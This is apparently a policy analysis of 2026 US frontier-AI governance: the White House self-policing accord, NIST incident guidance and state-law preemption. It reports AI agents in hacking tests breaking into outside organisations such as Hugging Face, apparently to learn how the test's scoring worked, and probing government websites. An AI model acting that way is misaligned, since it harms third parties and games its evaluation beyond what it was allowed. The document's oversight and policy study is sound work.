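The Pentagon complained that Claude might refuse a lawful task. In the summer of 2026, AI companies had the opposite problem. During tests, their agents entered the computer systems of outside organisations, which nobody had asked them to do. Trump and six companies then signed an accord under which each company would police its own models.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

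The largest known incident took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems, and four days later OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which were taking a test of hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published an independent investigation on 26 August. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked, not stealing the answers.

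Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency. In September Reuters reported that the company had disclosed a fourth incident. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites, and it paused the training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

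Hugging Face told the public about its attack before OpenAI did. In Anthropic's case, the public learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened. A company may be slow to notice what an agent did in a test, so the delay does not prove concealment. But slow detection is a serious weakness when the government relies on companies to watch their own models.

Until that summer, most American policy on frontier models focused on misuse. Pre-release testing and staged access do little when harm occurs during a developer's own tests, before outsiders can use the model. After July, officials also had to consider how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, and whether its developer would notice.

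### Four layers of control

The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists the people who signed it with Trump on 29 September: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House's later statement names SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, are not among the six.

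Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits". On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies' representatives, and CNA reported the dates they agreed on.

| Layer | What the company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
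| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and see that problems are fixed | First review by 31 January 2027, as an aim |

"Alignment" here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The controls should address cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, a list similar to the one the Commerce Department gave its testing unit in 2025. They should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) linked that wording to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

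The accord leaves most of the detail to the companies. It establishes no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the four promises do not define "independent". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that they stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls and will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

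Companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing what counts as a pass. The board committees' first reviews have the same deadline as the standards, so they could also take place before the standards exist. The companies set no date for finishing the first external audit, the step most likely to reveal a problem they had missed.

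### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names three other members:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic
- Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management and, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz

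*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump did not say what powers the force would have. So far its work has consisted of study and coordination. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the force adopted a charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The force asked the president's science and technology advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", the last of which was the subject raised by the summer's incidents. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), relying on Reuters, says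 the force should also examine how companies report AI incidents and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term, told the Wall Street Journal that he expected AI oversight to develop through discussion. He mentioned the risk models that financial firms built in cooperation with their regulators. That comparison supports stronger oversight than the accord provides. A large bank may use its own model to calculate how much capital it needs, but its supervisor has to approve the model first and can demand more capital. No official has such power over the six companies' controls.

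Clayton also said "the risk of not being first is high". If he means that falling behind is a security risk, he has a reason to avoid any control that slows the companies down, including one an auditor recommends.

### The October guidance on incidents

On 16 October the government's model-testing unit CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA published NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The ten practices are voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may also use them.

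The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, and they define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The harm need not involve hacking, and an unauthorised payment by an agent could also qualify. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident without becoming one.

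"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads, so the definition separates model conduct from misuse fairly clearly. The attack on Hugging Face fits the definition well, because OpenAI wanted its agents to attack only the targets in the test. Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. If a badly configured test presented a real company as a permitted target, the agent may have been following its instructions, and the people who set up the test made the mistake.

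Three of the ten practices concern reporting. Organisations should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that they should meet any existing legal duty to report, then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about incidents and near-misses. They should inform the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible, with no firm deadline. Parnes's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed. Parnes has a point, because an attacked organisation needs to know quickly which data and machines to check, and a developer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to wait.

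Still, the guidance improves on the White House's voluntary testing framework, which reportedly has no process for public incident reports. The guidance also recommends that organisations work with independent external auditors. An auditor who starts in December could use the ten practices provisionally until the companies agree on their own standard.

### What could make the promises bind

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called it nonbinding but said the December meeting "adds heft". Apart from state audit laws, a company that breaks its promises would mainly face laws and commercial pressures that predate the accord.

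Under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about something important to them. If a developer falsely claimed that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the Commission would have a fairly simple case. A claim of "robust internal controls" would be much harder to prove false, because people can reasonably disagree about what is robust.

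Facebook's history suggests how slowly this law can work. In 2012 the company settled the Commission's charges that it had broken its privacy promises. It paid no fine but accepted a 20-year order. Seven years later, in 2019, the Commission obtained a $5 billion penalty after accusing Facebook of violating the order. Ferguson could start the same process against an AI company. But he also belongs to the force that helps the companies carry out the accord, and a case against one of them would embarrass the president who signed it.

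Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts, even in private share sales, but American courts often dismiss claims based on vague or aspirational statements. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders over the chief executive's violations of the company's published ethics code, because it considered such a code aspirational. The dated promises of 3 December are more useful to an investor than the accord itself, because whether a company has hired an auditor is a matter of fact.

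Public companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. But the Securities and Exchange Commission's definition covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. A company whose agent breaks into someone else's network could fall outside this rule, although it might still have to tell investors about a large legal liability.

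The board committee may give the accord more legal force than its drafters intended. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to monitor a serious risk, or who knowingly ignore warnings. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed such a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused fatal listeria infections, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A committee that receives an auditor's warning about an AI model cannot easily claim ignorance. But any damages would normally go to the company, not to the organisation its AI agents attacked.

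Customers can write the promises into their contracts. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 workshop, with more than 400 participants, that identified a need for stronger terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities. For example, a hospital could require its supplier to report any control incident within 48 hours, and could sue if the supplier did not. That clause would not help organisations that have no contract with the supplier, and the victims of an escaped agent may well be among them.

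Insurers can demand safety measures as a condition of cover. The best example comes from American nuclear operators, which set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The institute's experts inspect plants and grade them. The operators' mutual insurer considers those grades when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection can raise an operator's premiums. AI insurers have far less data for setting prices, and some have preferred to withdraw. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies.

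The remaining pressure on companies is concern for their reputation, which works only if the public learns about incidents. The public knows about the July attack partly because Hugging Face disclosed it. A smaller victim might not notice an intrusion or know whose agent was responsible.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The accord follows an earlier voluntary scheme. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on what their models could do. Nvidia and seven others joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Of the six companies in Trump's accord, all but xAI had therefore made similar promises before.

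In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

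These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company that scores zero for protecting its model weights may still guard them well and say nothing because details could help a thief. But outsiders cannot distinguish it from a company that did nothing. The range of scores also shows that companies that had made the same promises gave the public very different amounts of evidence that they had kept them.

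Trump's accord is better designed in that it assigns responsibility to particular people and now has dates, but it may be harder to evaluate. In 2023 the companies promised public reports, which the researchers could grade. The accord doesn't require companies to publish anything, so someone repeating the study could find out whether each company had an auditor but perhaps not what the auditor found.

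### The case for self-policing

The clearest advantage of self-policing is speed. If the companies keep to their dates, they will have external auditors three months after signing the accord. Congress has not passed any of its bills on frontier models, and the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until more than five years after it proposed the Act.

Developers also have knowledge and access that officials lack. Their staff can watch a model throughout training, while government testers usually see it near the end. CAISI would struggle to monitor six companies continuously on its small budget. Expertise does not guarantee good results, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's experts set up the tests that went wrong, but an outside inspector would still depend on developers for information.

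Flexibility matters because the systems change quickly. A statute written in 2024 might have focused on chatbots and would then have needed amending once companies began testing hundreds of agents together, whereas the signatories can revise their standards at a meeting. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it left other questions unanswered. Zuckerberg, who has an obvious interest, welcomed the "multiple layers of audits and reviews", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

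### The case against it

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may avoid reporting bad news in order to keep the work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

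An AI audit is more complicated than a pollution reading. Hiring a large, well-known firm does not guarantee a reliable audit, even though such a firm has more reputation to lose than a small local one. The 2012 order required Facebook to hire an outside assessor every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers found the company's privacy controls effective for the period from early 2015 to early 2017, during which Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users.

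Companies pay their financial auditors too, and investors still find the audits useful. But after the Enron scandal, Congress added protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A board committee must choose the auditor, a public body inspects the auditor's work, and the auditor may not sell certain other services to the same client. The audit opinion is also published with the accounts. The accord has a board committee but none of the other protections.

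The accord also sets no penalties. A company that misses a deadline remains a signatory, and one that spends heavily on controls may lose ground to a rival that does not. The nuclear institute largely avoids this problem because it is backed by a federal regulator that can close a plant. Officials have some informal influence over AI companies, as when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, but they have not said what they would do about a broken promise.

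The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they need not wait for Congress before publishing audit results. When they set their minimum standards in January, they could agree to release a short summary of each audit, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Otherwise, a customer comparing two of the companies will know that both have auditors but not whether either failed its audit.

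## State safety laws and federal preemption

The White House accord sets no penalty for companies that break their promises, but California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for failing to publish a safety plan or report a serious incident. Illinois and New York have passed similar laws. These three states impose most of the binding duties in American law that apply specifically to frontier developers.

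One of the administration's main deregulatory aims is to remove state AI laws through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress can replace many state rules with one federal standard, or forbid state rules without replacing them. The choice matters a great deal for frontier safety because the federal government has no mandatory standard of its own.

### The December 2025 order

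Congress twice declined to block state AI laws in 2025. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, and a later attempt through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then turned to an executive order, signed on 11 December.

Trump's Executive Order 14365 objects to state laws on three grounds: fifty different regimes are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups; some states make companies "embed ideological bias" in their models; and some regulate conduct beyond their own borders. The order mentions national security only as a benefit of American leadership in AI, not as a reason for states to leave model safety to the federal government.

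He gave federal agencies six main tasks:

| Task | Responsible | Deadline | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Justice Department | 10 January 2026 | Formed on 9 January; known to have joined one suit, against Colorado |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state laws | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
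| Issue a notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Deadline missed; no notice known |
| Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission | 11 March 2026 | Commission sought comments on a draft from 1 July |
| Consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that overrides state ones | Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after the list appears | Deadline apparently not yet running |
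| Propose legislation | White House advisers | None | Framework released on 20 March |

Agencies also had to consider attaching conditions to their other grants. A state with an offending law might have to promise not to enforce that law while receiving the money.

Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most data-centre matters, or states' own purchase and use of AI. Frontier safety is not among these exceptions. The child-safety exception covers only the proposal for legislation and does not limit the task force, so the Attorney General could still sue over a child-safety law. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) describes the exception more broadly, as a carve-out from the federal preemption efforts.

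### What the president can do without Congress

Under the Constitution, federal statutes override conflicting state laws. Federal regulations can too, if Congress has given an agency the power to issue them. An executive order only instructs federal officials, so a state AI law remains enforceable until Congress or a court displaces it.

People on both sides of the dispute accept that the president cannot eliminate state AI laws on his own. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, said that the authority ultimately lies with Congress (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026)). The president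 can still sue states, withhold money from them, or use agencies' existing powers against their laws.

To win a lawsuit, the Justice Department must show that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. One of the order's main theories is that states are regulating interstate commerce, which the Constitution assigns to Congress. Courts strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade excessively. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork sold in the state, although farmers outside California raised nearly all of it. A California AI law is therefore not invalid merely because a developer finds it easier to follow California's rule everywhere.

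The money comes from a $42.45 billion programme to extend broadband. States will have about $21 billion left after building their networks, and Trump wanted to deny it to states with onerous AI laws. House Democrats called any such condition "blatantly unlawful" because Congress had already set aside the money for the states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for the notice, and Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that states were still waiting for guidance on the money at the end of September.

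The threat affected state legislators anyway. Missouri lawmakers hesitated over a bill that would make people or companies liable for harm caused by AI, because the state stood to lose $900 million. Louisiana representatives dropped or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them that the White House objected (Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026)). A Commerce official had said that the department would target only a "handful" of laws that directly affect AI development. But when Senator Brian Schatz asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether states should avoid legislating on AI, Lutnick spoke of agreeing on best practices and did not say what makes a law "onerous". Without a list of targeted laws, a cautious legislator has to treat almost any AI bill as a risk.

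The administration has achieved less through agency powers. Under the theory in Trump's order, a state law that requires a model to alter its truthful answers forces the company to deceive its customers, and so conflicts with the ban on deception that the Federal Trade Commission enforces. EPIC told the Commission in July that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. Even a final policy statement would only give the Commission's interpretation of its statute, which a court would not have to accept.

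### Colorado, and why the frontier-safety laws escaped

Trump named only one state law in his order, Colorado's 2024 act against "algorithmic discrimination". The act required developers of AI used in important decisions, such as hiring and health care, to take reasonable care to protect people from discriminatory results. Companies using these systems would have had to carry out annual impact assessments.

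Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. It argued, among other things, that the act would force it to change its Grok model's output and would regulate conduct in other states. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. It argued more narrowly that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies guard against unintended discrimination while exempting efforts to increase diversity (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026).

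The court stayed enforcement on 27 April without ruling on the merits, after Colorado's attorney general joined the other parties in asking for a pause. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices, record-keeping and rights for people who receive an adverse decision. The federal government may have added to the pressure to change the act, but that pressure began earlier. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, and legislators had delayed it in August 2025, before Trump's order, to allow time for a rewrite (National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026)). The state had already repealed the act when the Federal Trade Commission used it as an example in July.

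As far as is publicly known, the federal government has not sued over any of the three frontier-safety laws. Its main arguments against Colorado would work poorly against them, because a duty to publish a safety plan does not classify people by race or sex or change a model's answers. This difference in treatment fits the administration's wider record, in which measures against discrimination have fared worse than measures against weapons and hacking.

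The three frontier-safety laws may have escaped preemption largely because the agencies were late, which weakens the evidence that officials chose to spare them. Trump told Commerce to list laws that may compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the frontier-safety laws consist largely of disclosure duties. The proposed federal reporting standard would threaten them more than it threatened Colorado's act, but the deadline for starting work on it depends on Commerce's list, which the department has apparently not published. The Federal Communications Commission would also have to show that its powers over wire and radio communication extend to training AI models.

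### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a frontier-safety law in 2024, saying it burdened developers too much. SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, relies mainly on transparency. Its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations matches the general threshold in Biden's revoked reporting rule. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites a projection that about 30 models would exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by early 2030. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the number of companies affected should be much smaller than the number of models.

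| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | Developers above the same two thresholds | Certain large frontier developers |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one | Establish and publish one |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report to the state |
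| Independent audit | Not under SB 53 | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Signed in July 2026 |

California's maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California adopted separate auditing laws in September 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) groups SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws aimed at catastrophic risks from a few developers, though they differ in scope and mechanics.

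California requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, but lets them decide most of its content, so a company can comply more easily by promising less. The law still adds to the White House accord by making it illegal for a developer to ignore its published plan and allowing the state's attorney general to sue those that do.

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the frontier developer OpenAI, but he appears to have relied on much older law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He alleged that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests, and called the July attack one of 80 known incidents. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he challenges, according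 to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on his allegations.

SB 53 may simply have been a poor fit for the case. Under the law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent can break into another company's servers without meeting either condition. General law covers more kinds of harm, but a developer may not learn what counts as adequate security until a judge decides, perhaps years later.

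### The March framework

In its National Policy Framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws" that the administration considers too burdensome. WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) lists the framework's main concerns as children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. Chilson read the framework as an attempt to build "a larger tent" by addressing the objections most likely to stop a bill. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, said the framework lacked strong accountability for AI companies.

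Republican states passed some of the laws at risk. Texas, for example, forbids developing AI that encourages people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor, said a federal statute based on the framework could "knock out parts of Texas's AI code while leaving some parts standing".

The framework recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, which it described as an interstate matter that affects foreign policy and national security. In place of state regulation, it proposed that the government "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" about frontier models, in consultation with industry, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such plans could be useful, but they would not require developers to do anything. If Congress enacted the framework as written, it would end the states' safety requirements without creating a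 federal equivalent.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a different bargain on 4 June 2026. Their 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years. In return, it would have placed federal duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) and Tech Times describe the main ones:

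- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the results of risk assessments before each release
- undergo an audit every six months by a licensed independent organisation
- report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger

The draft used the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as Anthropic's bill: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It covered mostly the same dangers but included all weapons of mass destruction, not only biological ones.

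On frontier safety, the draft was stricter than the state laws. It required two audits a year, while Illinois will require one from 2028. It also allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 30 days could cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. The draft would also have given CAISI, the federal testing unit, a statutory basis and $100 million a year, ten times its current budget.

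States would have lost more authority in other areas. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. The office described the frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". States could still have regulated the use of AI and enforced their civil-rights, privacy and consumer laws.

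MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports objections from the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, and from Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carson said that states had served as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. Thirty-six state attorneys general had signed a joint statement against any broad federal preemption of AI laws (Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit* (2026)). Their objection is serious even though the draft imposed strict duties. A state that discovered a new danger in how companies train models could not have acted on it for three years, which is a long time in this field.

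Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft so each part could go to the right committee. Eleven bills, covering subjects such as research and education, passed the House Science Committee in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined vote in December.

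The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law, so Bonta could probably still bring his nuisance case. But these three areas cover most of what the frontier-safety laws require.

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan announced a different approach called "floor preemption". A federal floor lets states keep or pass stricter laws, while a federal ceiling stops them from requiring more than federal law does. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling. Audit rules are harder to compare, because a yearly audit with published results might protect the public better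 or worse than two confidential audits, and someone would have to decide which counted as stricter.

Lau and colleagues add that Trahan's version would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not accepted her changes. By early December 2026, neither the FRONTIER Act nor any of the federal testing bills had become law, and all of them will lapse in January. Trahan will have a friendlier House in the next Congress, but Trump can still veto her bill.

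In the elections, Democrats won six more governorships, which will give them 30 once the winners take office. They also won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. More states are therefore likely to pass AI laws and defend them in court.

### How the companies' positions moved

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would relieve developers of burdensome state laws. OpenAI and Meta later lobbied against SB 53, then accepted it. Anthropic publicly endorsed the law (SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way*). In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Anthropic has proposed its own bill.

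OpenAI's position changed only in part between 2025 and 2026. It still preferred national rules to state rules, but it no longer insisted that the national rules be voluntary. By then California was enforcing its law, and New York and Illinois had passed theirs, so a federal statute would have added less to OpenAI's burden than in early 2025.

Frontier developers may also accept compulsory rules more readily if their rivals have to follow them too. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that disclosure, transparency and outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, according to Saxena. The FRONTIER Act covers roughly the same subjects, which suggests that preemption is the sponsors' main remaining problem.

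Other technology companies still prioritize removing state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would increase tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few of them concern frontier safety, so the total is little indication of what the three laws in the table cost.

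### Whether Washington should decide alone

Supporters of leaving frontier safety to the federal government cite its duty to defend the country and its classified knowledge of weapons and hackers. A model that helps someone in Illinois make a biological weapon endangers people in every state. Developers also sell the same model throughout the country, so California's legislature can end up setting rules for people who did not elect it. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who supported the Great American AI Act, said America should not fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws".

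These are good reasons for Congress to pass a federal law, but weaker reasons to cancel state laws before it does. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain their precautions and report serious incidents, and lets them remove details from published documents to protect national security. California does not try to run the country's defence or decide which models are safe enough to release. The law also lets the state accept compliance with a comparable federal incident-reporting standard once one exists.

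The complaint that state laws create a patchwork of rules is weaker for safety laws than for laws on hiring or chatbots. A developer can publish one plan that satisfies both California and New York, and meet both reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. Trump's concern for start-ups hardly applies, because the main duties in both states fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. The burden would grow if many more states passed laws with conflicting definitions or different audit methods. Supporters of federal preemption can fairly argue that Congress should act before that happens.

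But if Congress removed the state laws without adopting a standard, federal officials would have to rely mainly on voluntary testing, the accord and emergency measures such as the export-control letter to Anthropic. General laws on negligence and consumer protection would remain, but they mostly work after someone is harmed. American developers that sell in Europe would still have to obey the EU's AI Act. They would then owe their main binding duties on frontier safety to the European Commission, even though the policy is meant to keep American national security under American control.
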